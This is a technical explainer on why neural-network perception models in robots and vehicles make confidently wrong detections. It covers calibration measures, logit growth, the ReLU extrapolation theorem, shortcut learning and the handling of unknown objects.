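# Overconfident errors in robot perception and why they are hard to explain

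## What does a perception model report, and what does its confidence score mean?

Robots and automated vehicles rely on perception models, which are neural networks trained to turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (distance measurement with laser pulses) into statements about what is present and where. Engineers supply many examples labelled by people, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" for a cropped photograph. An object detector outputs boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

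These outputs are sometimes wrong, and the machine usually acts on them before any person could check. An overconfident error is a wrong output whose confidence score is high enough for the machine to act on it as if it were true. Discussions of such errors tend to confuse a wrong label, a wrong confidence score and a wrong action. The three can occur separately, and following one picture through the machine is the easiest way to see how they differ.

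### From camera frame to movement

The public dataset nuScenes, for example, contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes the recording cars in detail. They carried six cameras, a lidar and five radars. Each camera took 12 images a second, which the nuScenes team cropped to 1600 by 900 pixels. A detector receives each image as a grid of 1.44 million pixels with three colour values each. Its network passes these values through its layers and computes one raw number per class for each of many candidate boxes. This number, called a logit, can be of any size, positive or negative.

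Classifiers and many detectors turn logits into scores with the softmax function. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use it in this form:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit for class k and K is the number of classes. The label is the class with the largest p, and that p is the confidence score. Suppose the only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, with logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the values of p are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

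Each score is a share of the same total, so the scores add up to 1 whether the image shows a pedestrian, a mattress on the road or only mud on the lens. Subtracting 10 from all three logits shrinks every exponential by the same factor and leaves the scores unchanged. The softmax score therefore measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others on the list, but doesn't show whether the evidence was weak for all of them. Some detectors add a "background" class to the list. Others give each class its own sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that all the scores can be low together. Neither design guarantees a low score on a strange input, because training tends to push the leading logit far ahead of the rest.

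An object detector outputs a list of detections. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) represents each one as a triple of location, class and confidence score. Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one object, and a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring one. A threshold then removes every box with a low score. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian with a score of 0.45 is dropped from the list, and the rest of the robot receives the same data as it would from an empty street. The 2023 framework assigns a confidence of 0 to every location without a box, a mathematical convenience that also fairly describes what the later stages have to work with.

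Next, a tracker links detections from successive frames into one object with an identity and a path. It can bridge a frame or two in which the detector found nothing. For longer lapses, Fong and colleagues describe a measure called longest gap duration, arguing that losing an object for several seconds is worse than breaking its path into many short pieces. The best entry in the 2019 nuScenes tracking challenge scored 1.38 seconds on this measure, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020). A car at 50 km/h covers 19 metres in that time. Trackers have improved since that challenge.

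Finally, the planner chooses the robot's movement from what the perception model reports. A wrong label may affect that choice a great deal or not at all. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 metres a second and bicycles 4, so a planner that predicts motion by class would place a pedestrian mislabelled as a cyclist more than five metres too far along after two seconds. If the pedestrian is behind a fence, the same mistake changes nothing. Since 2020 the nuScenes benchmark has included a measure of how much a detector's mistakes affect planning. It compares the plan a planner would make from the detector's boxes with the plan it would make from boxes that people drew, and a value of 0 means that the mistakes had no effect on the plan. The car may also drive on when the label is right, as it was for the pedestrian with a score of 0.45.

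### Kinds of error

Evaluators judge whether a box is right by comparing it with one that a person has drawn around the object. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area the boxes cover. The result, intersection over union (IoU), is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical ones. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, sorts errors into six types using two IoU cut-offs, 0.5 and 0.1.

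| Error | Definition | Has a confidence score? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object, but the wrong class | Yes |
| Wrong position | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Wrong label and position | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Duplicate | Right class and position, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object | Yes |
| Object reported where there is none | IoU of 0.1 or less with every real object | Yes |
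| Missed object | A real object that no box matches and that no wrong label or position accounts for | No |

Missed objects, the last row, are hard to assess because they may have no box to score. Bolya and colleagues estimate how much each type of error lowers a detector's performance by correcting the errors and computing performance again. Correcting missed objects this way would have meant adding boxes, and they could not determine what score to give an added box, so they removed the missed objects from the count instead. More recently, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, built an estimator that gives the probability of each kind of error for every box a detector outputs, but it gives no estimate for an object without a box. A safeguard such as "slow down when the score is low" fails for the same reason,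 unless the robot also keeps and checks the boxes below the threshold, and even then a missed object may have no box.

These error types describe outcomes and are a poor guide to causes. A detector that labels a cyclist as a car has both reported a car that isn't there and missed the cyclist, so *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) counts wrong labels and wrong positions among the ways a detector can miss an object. The same study found that the errors TIDE categorizes as wrong position came mostly from the part of the detector that classifies objects.

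How much overlap is enough depends on the task. Bolya and colleagues contrast tumour detection, where a doctor can correct the outline by hand, with robotic grasping, where a slightly misplaced box can make the gripper fail. The required overlap also affects how good a detector looks. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) tested seven detectors on images of people with wheelchairs, canes and walkers. They measured average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. When they raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.75, DINO's average precision fell from 55.6% to 24.1%, while YOLOX's fell only from 69.5% to 61.9%. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) points out that the overlap rule also affects how trustworthy the confidence scores appear, because it determines which boxes count as correct.

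### Calibration

A confidence score of 0.95 can be read as a 95% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the share of outputs that prove correct. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the outputs with score p is correct. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

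A single output can show that a label is wrong, but not that the detector's scores are miscalibrated. A wrong box with a score of 0.95 may come from a well-calibrated detector, since one in twenty such boxes should be wrong. Detecting miscalibration requires collecting many outputs and comparing their scores with how often they are correct.

Evaluators usually plot that count in a reliability diagram. They sort outputs into bins by score (0.9 to 1.0, for example) and plot the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average score. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew one for a 110-layer image classifier and found that its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

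A reliability diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds. The expected calibration error (ECE) brings these numbers in as weights:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The n outputs are divided into M bins. Bin m holds n_m outputs with average confidence conf_m, and a fraction acc_m of them are correct. For detectors, acc_m is precision, the fraction of reported boxes that are correct. *Cal-DETR* (2023) presents this version under the name D-ECE.

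For example, a detector might give 800 of 1,000 detections a score of 0.95 and the other 200 a score of 0.60. If 720 of the first group are right (90%), the detector is overconfident there by 0.05. If 130 of the second group are right (65%), it is underconfident there by 0.05. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. Without the absolute value bars in the formula, the two errors would partly cancel, leaving a gap of only 0.03 between the average confidence of 0.88 and the overall precision of 0.85.

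The two halves of that 0.05 affect a robot differently. The underconfident group may make it hesitate needlessly. The overconfident group contains 80 wrong boxes, twice the 40 expected from the scores, and a planner would treat all of them as near certain. The example also supports the caution from Nakaya and colleagues that low confidence alone does not mark an output as an error, since almost two thirds of the boxes scored at 0.60 were right.

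### What a good average can conceal

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Among its outputs with a score of 0.99, one in a hundred is wrong. If a camera runs at 12 frames a second and the model outputs one such box per frame, about seven of the 720 boxes each minute will be wrong. Calibration doesn't measure how those errors are spread over time. If they were scattered singly through the minute, they would do little harm, because the tracker would smooth them over. But neighbouring frames look almost alike, and whatever caused the error in one is probably still there in the next. The seven errors may well arrive together, as half a second of consistent and confident error.

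A predictor can also be calibrated but useless. In their survey of calibration theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) note that a predictor that always outputs the average is perfectly calibrated. If the detector in the example gave every box a score of 0.85, its ECE would drop from 0.05 to zero, but the scores would no longer separate better boxes from worse ones.

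More seriously for safety, the guarantee holds only on average over everything the evaluator tested. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer test that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of people. Sixty per cent of the group have cancer, but it may contain one subgroup in which everybody has it and another in which only 20% do. The score is then wrong for both subgroups, even though it is right for the group as a whole. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy in the scores the grouping loss, and no calibration measure detects it.

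The effect can be extreme for a rare group. The *data card nuScenes* lists 503 boxes around people in wheelchairs, or 0.04% of the dataset's boxes, compared with 208,240 around adult pedestrians. If a detector gave all 503 wheelchair boxes a wrong label with a score of 0.95 but was perfectly calibrated on everything else, its ECE would rise by only about 0.0004.

The dataset has 23 annotated classes, but its official detection benchmark merges similar ones and drops those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, leaving ten. Neither wheelchair users nor strollers are among them, so an evaluator who follows the benchmark gets no separate results for wheelchair users. Liu and colleagues surveyed other well-known driving datasets, including KITTI, Waymo and Cityscapes, and found that they do not separate people with mobility aids from other pedestrians either. Their own collection has over 28,000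 images, but they filmed all of it in one Montréal parking lot, with graduate students playing the parts. How detectors score real wheelchair users on real streets is still largely unmeasured.

The evidence about children is better. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and compared how often they missed children and adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations, and overall the detectors missed children more often. ECE doesn't measure this, because it counts only the boxes a detector reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 detections, raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the 200 boxes at 0.60 and turns 130 real objects into missed objects, but the ECE is still exactly 0.05. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) summarises a critique by Kuzucu and colleagues, who identified neglect of missed objects and sensitivity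 to the threshold among the drawbacks of the standard way of evaluating detectors.

Researchers have proposed finer measures. The maximum calibration error is the error in the worst bin rather than the average across bins. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) reports a criticism that ECE is biased towards bins with many examples, which the average calibration error addresses by giving every bin equal weight. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) measures calibration separately for boxes of different sizes and in different parts of the image. Multicalibration, which Gopalan and Hu discuss, goes furthest, requiring calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups. But somebody has to choose the subgroups and have enough data on each, and 503 boxes spread over several score bins would leave few for each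 subgroup.

All of these figures, including ECE, describe a model on the particular data used to measure them. They may no longer apply after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. The standard methods for correcting scores assume that there is no such shift. *nuScenes* reports that two camera-based detectors lost 55% and 58% of their average precision on night scenes, and a lidar-based one lost 36%, relative to the full test set, even though night scenes were as common in the training data as in the test data. A delivery robot that works mostly after dark would meet such scenes far more often than the test set did, so a calibration figure from the full set would be a poor guide to its calibration at night. Measuring average calibration again under the new conditions would help only in part. Perez-Lebel and colleagues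 found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language models, notably under distribution shift, so scores that are right on average after dark can still be wrong for particular groups of people.

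## Why can a network be highly confident and wrong?

A network can be highly confident and wrong because of how engineers build and train it. Researchers have explained four causes in some detail: a fixed list of labels, a training rule that keeps raising the logits, the geometry of common network layers, and features that predict the label only in data similar to the training data. A single error can have several of these causes.

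### A fixed list of labels

A classifier always picks a class from its list, so an input that belongs to none of those classes gets a wrong label. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Its confidence averaged 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. A confidence cut-off low enough to accept 95% of the test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

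The fixed list of labels explains the wrong label but only partly explains the high score. With ten classes, the leading softmax score can be as low as 0.1, and a network could in principle give that score to every house number. Hein and colleagues came fairly close by adding images of random noise to the training and penalising confident outputs on these images and on slightly altered versions of them. The retrained network had the same ten labels and made slightly fewer errors on CIFAR-10, and its average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other kinds of things, its average confidence stayed at 0.76. A robot is more likely to meet an unfamiliar object, like those in CIFAR-100, than a screen of noise. Object detectors can also report nothing, so they may miss an unknown object instead of mislabelling it.

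### Logits that grow during training

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

$$\ell = -\ln p_y$$

where p_y is the score for the correct class. The loss would be zero if that score were 1, but a softmax score reaches 1 only when the logits are infinitely far apart. Pushing them further apart therefore always lowers the loss on a correctly classified example. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, also points to the labels that usually accompany this loss, which give one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0. A blurred figure that people would argue about gets the same target as a clear one.

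Suppose the logits for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 2, 1 and 0. The score for pedestrian is 0.67. Multiplying all three logits by five gives 10, 5 and 0, and raises the score to 0.993, although the predicted label and the evidence in the picture are unchanged. If the object is a pedestrian, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.007. If it is a cyclist, the loss rises from 1.41 to 5.01.

Whether larger logits reduce the loss thus depends on how many training examples the network still gets wrong. If it mistakes one example in ten in this way, the average loss is 0.51 both before and after the multiplication. If it gets every example right, the multiplication removes 98% of the loss, and multiplying again removes most of the rest. Mistakes on the training data therefore limit the network's confidence, but a network large enough to fit all its training data no longer has this limit.

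Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens next in a simple case. They studied linear classifiers, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs, and gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that each lower the loss. They assumed that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. No finite set of weights then minimises the loss. After t steps the weights are

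$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all. The direction of the weights settles down while their length keeps increasing. Any new input that isn't exactly on the boundary between two classes therefore gets a score that approaches 1, even if it is on the wrong side.

The same paper reports an experiment with a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The theorem doesn't cover the whole of such a network, but the pattern was similar on CIFAR-10:

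| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (norm) of the weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Error on training images | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Error on new images | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Loss on new images | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

As training went on, the network misclassified fewer new images, but its loss on new images more than doubled because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes. If those mistakes accounted for nearly all of the loss, the final network gave the correct class a score of about two in a million on a typical misclassified image.

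Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence in a 110-layer network, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its test loss rose. An engineer who selects models by accuracy would keep the later, more overconfident version.

Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks one feature at a time. Adding layers, or more filters per layer, tended to reduce classification error but raised the ECE substantially. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Yet the best image classifiers of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of examples, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. They could not pinpoint why batch normalisation had this effect,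 and they wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these factors.

Later theory provides part of the missing explanation. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-class linear classifier with more weights than training examples and labels that depend partly on chance. They proved that the calibration error stays above a fixed positive value if gradient descent runs indefinitely, but shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows if training stops at the right moment. That moment depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the result doesn't show practitioners when to stop. Wu and colleagues also proved that stopping early gives weights similar to those from a penalty on large weights. The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and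 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. This similarity fits what Guo and colleagues observed about weight decay.

A classifier can be overconfident without excess capacity. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few weights.

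The size of the logits depends heavily on the loss. In the small networks compared in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), training with cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as training with squared error did. The optimisation method seems to matter less for whether the logits grow, since *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extends the analysis of separable data from gradient descent to Adam and Muon, both widely used for large models.

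According to *No Free Efficiency* (2026), larger logits don't necessarily worsen calibration, but they do where a group of outputs is already overconfident and its accuracy doesn't also rise. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens on new images and not on the training set, using the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. Once every training example has a positive margin, further logit growth brings the training ECE towards zero, because the network is nearly certain and always right on those examples. A misclassified new image has a negative margin, and nothing in training pushes it up. When they trained a small network with Muon, its training ECE dropped to almost zero while its test ECE stayed high.

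Morosini and colleagues then added terms to the loss that favour margins that persist under small changes to the image. For a 20-layer network trained with Muon on CIFAR-10, the test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 and accuracy rose slightly. Changing the margins and measuring the effect on calibration gives better evidence of a cause than comparing designs, though this experiment covers only small image-classification tasks.

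### Inputs far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a very common type of network gives near-certain scores to inputs that are far enough from anything in its training data. The type is the ReLU network. A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The theorem states that for almost any input x, and for any small number ε, there is a scaling factor α and a class k such that

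$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where p_k(αx) is the softmax score the network gives to class k for the scaled input. As α increases further, the score tends to 1. The proof has three steps.

1. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so its logits are Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.
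2. Multiplying x by a growing α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, beyond some α the line stays in a single region for good.
3. In that last region every logit changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.

If the logits in the last region were 0.3α, 0.1α and 0, the highest softmax score would be 0.39 at α = 1, 0.84 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Scaling up the input increases the differences between the logits, as weight growth does during training.

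The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and average or maximum pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, since their logits would then rise at the same rate. Hein and colleagues say that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition. The proof does not depend on what the network learned. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, only means that a larger α is needed. The problem does depend on the architecture, however. Hein and colleagues also prove that, far from the data, radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples, give nearly equal scores to all classes.

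Camera images have a maximum brightness, so nobody can scale them indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. To test what happens within the valid range, they multiplied each of a set of random noise images by the smallest factor that produced a confidence of 99.9%, then moved the pixel values back into that range. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1, which would leave about seven-eighths of the values at maximum brightness. Across networks trained on four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. Training with noise images reduced that share to between 0% and 50%, depending on the dataset.

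Networks were already known to give confident outputs on meaningless images. As early evidence, Hein and colleagues cite the "fooling images" of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), which people could not recognise as anything but which networks classified with high confidence. These images show that a camera could record something meaningless that a network would classify confidently. They are little evidence of how often that would happen, because the researchers deliberately searched for them.

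The evidence is more reassuring for unfamiliar images that nobody has designed to fool a network. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, rotation and drawings in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved closer to a constant, roughly the best guess possible without the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that constant is a score of about 0.1 for each class. Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the network's built-in constants determined the output. The pattern did not hold for images deliberately altered to cause errors.

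These results are compatible with the theorem because Kang and colleagues limit the size of the input in their theoretical analysis, whereas Hein and colleagues let it grow without limit. Even if confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs, many errors can still be confident. The CIFAR-10 network was less confident about house numbers than about its own test images, but its average confidence on the house numbers, 0.80, would still be well above a threshold of 0.5. For a robot with an ordinary camera, the theorem is mainly a reason not to assume that strange inputs get low scores, and is a poor estimate of how often they get high ones.

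### Shortcut features

Some confident errors occur on clear images of familiar things. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under other conditions. A shortcut feature is the pattern such a rule relies on.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the class. At least three rules fit the training images: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test images from the same source fit all three rules, so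 a high test score can't show which one a network has learned.

Networks can also learn shortcuts from ordinary datasets. Cows mostly stand on grass, and networks that recognise them there can fail when the cow is on a beach. One network described an empty green hillside as a "herd of grazing sheep". Another appeared to detect pneumonia in X-ray images but did surprisingly badly on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Texture can also serve as a shortcut. Standard networks classified a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant as an elephant.

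A model's score can be high exactly where a shortcut misleads it. Suppose a model computes a single logit for "cow" by adding 4 if there is grass and 1 if there is a cow-shaped outline, and subtracting 4 if there is sand. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a score. An image with grass but no cow-shaped outline or sand has a logit of 4, which gives a "cow" score of about 0.98 even if there is no cow.

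| Image | Logit | Score for "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 5 | 0.993 |
| Grass, no cow | 4 | 0.98 |
| Cow on sand | −3 | 0.05 |

The empty meadow gets almost the same score as the cow on grass because it contains the most heavily weighted feature in full. When the cow is on the beach, the model is 95% confident that there is no cow, which for a vehicle would be a missed object. The score adds up the features that are present but doesn't measure whether grass still reliably indicates a cow. Grass got its large weight because it nearly always indicated a cow in training, and minimizing cross-entropy kept increasing that weight. Many pictures of empty meadows in the training data would have reduced it.

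Measuring calibration on familiar data won't expose the problem. If nearly every meadow in the test set has a cow in it, a cow score of 0.98 for any image of a meadow is about right. Selecting the model with the best test result may even make the problem worse. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a simplified regression model, reliance on a spurious feature trades off against loss on familiar data, so some reliance can improve the test result.

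Experiments link shortcuts to overconfidence more directly. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined networks trained on medical images that contained a shortcut and found unusually high confidence in their intermediate layers. In the larger of two networks, this signal was weak when the shortcut appeared equally often in both classes of the images used to decide when to stop training. It was much stronger when those images shared the shortcut with the training data, as they would if an engineer split one collection at random into the two sets.

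In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that changes in weather, lighting and sensors mainly alter the fine detail of an image, and that networks often use this detail as a shortcut. To reduce this reliance, they blurred some of the training images with a filter based on JPEG compression. Filtering alone made the network underconfident on familiar images, so they also blocked changes to the weights that would worsen calibration on those images. They report a 40% reduction in calibration error on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. The result supports the link between shortcuts and overconfidence, but the method also uses loss functions designed to improve calibration, which may explain part of the improvement.

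*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning was spread across all the layers. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and the later ones by losing information about the object. Engineers therefore can't simply find one faulty part of the network and replace it.

### Transformers and pretrained models

Much of this research used convolutional networks trained from scratch on small images. Many current perception models are transformers, whose layers compute how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. Engineers also often adapt someone else's model, pretrained on a much larger dataset. The four mechanisms don't apply equally well to these newer models.

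| Mechanism | Strength of the evidence | Transformers and pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of labels | Certain for the label, by the definition of softmax; experiments for the high scores | Applies to any model that must choose from a list |
| Growing logits | Proof for linear classifiers; experiments for deep networks | Proof applies to a new last layer on a frozen model if the data are separable |
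| Inputs far from the data | Proof for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs | Proof doesn't cover standard transformers |
| Shortcut features | Experiments; proofs for simplified models | Applies, though the shortcuts may differ |

The theorem of Hein and colleagues assumes that the network is linear within each region, but a transformer's attention layers are not. Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, so a much larger input doesn't produce much larger values in later layers. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps a network's expected outputs within a fixed bound for every input, whereas comparable networks without one can produce outputs of any size. Their proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained with squared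 error. A bound on the logits also doesn't rule out high confidence, since logits of 10, 5 and 0 already give a score of 0.993. The experiments of Kang and colleagues don't settle how image transformers behave either, because the only transformer they describe in their main tests worked on text.

The logit growth argument applies most directly when engineers freeze a pretrained model and train only a new last layer on their own images. The inputs to that layer are then fixed, as the proof by Soudry and colleagues requires. If the new dataset is small enough for the layer to classify every image correctly, the layer's weights will keep growing until training stops or weight decay limits them. Pretraining may be less prone to this, because a model that can't fit all of a vast dataset keeps making training errors, which limit its confidence. That would be consistent with findings in the 2025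 review of calibration metrics that recent models without convolutions are among the best calibrated, and that a model's structure affects calibration more than its size does.

Shortcuts are harder to eliminate. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases, which more data of the same kind won't remove. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) cites recent work showing that reliance on shortcuts is common across machine-learning benchmarks. According to *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), shortcuts can take different forms in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and some are patterns that people can't notice. An engineer who has removed the known shortcuts from one model therefore can't assume that its replacement is free of shortcuts, even if both were trained on the same images.

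## What do object detectors do with things they were not trained to recognise?

The official nuScenes detection benchmark has ten classes, far fewer than the kinds of object on a street. An unknown object is one whose kind is not on the detector's list of labels. The detector either draws a box around it and attaches a known label, or outputs no box above its threshold. Only a mislabelled object has a confidence score to inspect, because an ignored object, like any other missed object, has no box.

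### Mislabelled or ignored

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) were the first to state the problem formally, in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They called it open-set object detection. They examined detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with labels for 20 classes, which include cows but not elephants. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, labelled an elephant as a cow with a score of 0.96. RetinaNet, which has a different design, also reported a cow where there was none, with a score of 0.77. Discarding detections that score below 0.5 would not remove either error.

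Detectors have ways of rejecting objects they were not trained to recognise, but Dhamija and colleagues explain why each falls short. Faster R-CNN has a background class, which it learns from regions without known objects, but no dataset can include every other kind of object. The background score often exceeds the correct class's score even for known objects, so in practice the software doesn't let it overrule the other classes. RetinaNet scores each class separately, but a region can get a high score however far it is from the training examples. The YOLO detectors of the time first computed an objectness score, which their designers presented as the probability that a region contained a known object, but the score was also high for many unknown objects.

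Training rewards a detector for finding labelled objects and ignoring everything else in the picture, including unlabelled objects. Dhamija and colleagues therefore treat rejection as the right response to an unknown object. This suits software that searches photographs for cows, but a vehicle must detect an elephant in its path to avoid hitting it, even if it was not trained to recognise elephants.

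It is also unclear what should count as an unknown object. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that the usual formulation is fundamentally flawed because it allows an unlimited variety of unknown objects. An image classifier only has to determine whether its one input is familiar, but a detector would also have to determine whether a drain cover, a shadow or a car's wing mirror is an object. They propose counting only new kinds within a broader category that the user names, such as a new kind of vehicle. This makes results easier to interpret, but a test restricted to vehicles would leave out a mattress on the road.

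### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have proposed many scores that estimate how unfamiliar an input is without retraining the network. The simplest is the maximum softmax score, which is the ordinary confidence score of a softmax classifier. It has all the weaknesses that the previous section described. The energy score uses the same logits differently:

$$S = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

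where z_k is the logit for class k and a low S indicates an unfamiliar input. (The energy itself is −S.) For the logits of 4, 1 and 0 in the earlier pedestrian example, S is 4.07. Subtracting 10 from each logit, which doesn't change the softmax score, lowers S to −5.93. The energy score can therefore show that the evidence was weak for every class. It cannot help if the network computes a large logit for the unknown object.

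Other scores use the features, the list of numbers that the network computes for each box just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a box's features f are from the nearest class average:

$$d = \min_{c} \sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu_c)}$$

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose that cars typically vary by 1 unit in one feature and by 10 in another, independent one. A box that is 5 units from the average in only the first feature has a distance of 5, but a box that is 5 units from the average in only the second has a distance of 0.5. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest stored training examples and makes no assumption about the shape of each class. Both scores depend on the network having learned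 features that separate the unknown object from the known classes. If it has learned to recognise horses by features that zebras share, a zebra will be close to the horses.

Whichever score they use, engineers must choose a cut-off. They commonly set it so that 95% of known objects pass, and the system wrongly flags the other 5% as unknown.

A typical detector produces about 1,000 candidate boxes per image, but the software computes these unfamiliarity scores only for boxes that survive the threshold and the removal of duplicates. An ignored object has no surviving box, so there are no logits or features from which to compute a score.

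One way around this is to judge the whole image. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, calculated each image's uncertainty by averaging 1 minus the confidence score over its three most confident boxes. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUROC was 94% to 95% for general photographs and about 97% for detectors trained on driving scenes. They attribute these results to the very large number of empty regions in a detector's training data, which keeps its confidence scores for unfamiliar inputs lower than they might otherwise be. Detectors may therefore be less prone to overconfidence on unfamiliar images than the classifiers in the previous section.

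However, the unfamiliar images in this test contained no known objects. A street scene with three clearly visible cars and a mattress would count as familiar by this measure, because the three boxes with the highest confidence would be around the cars.

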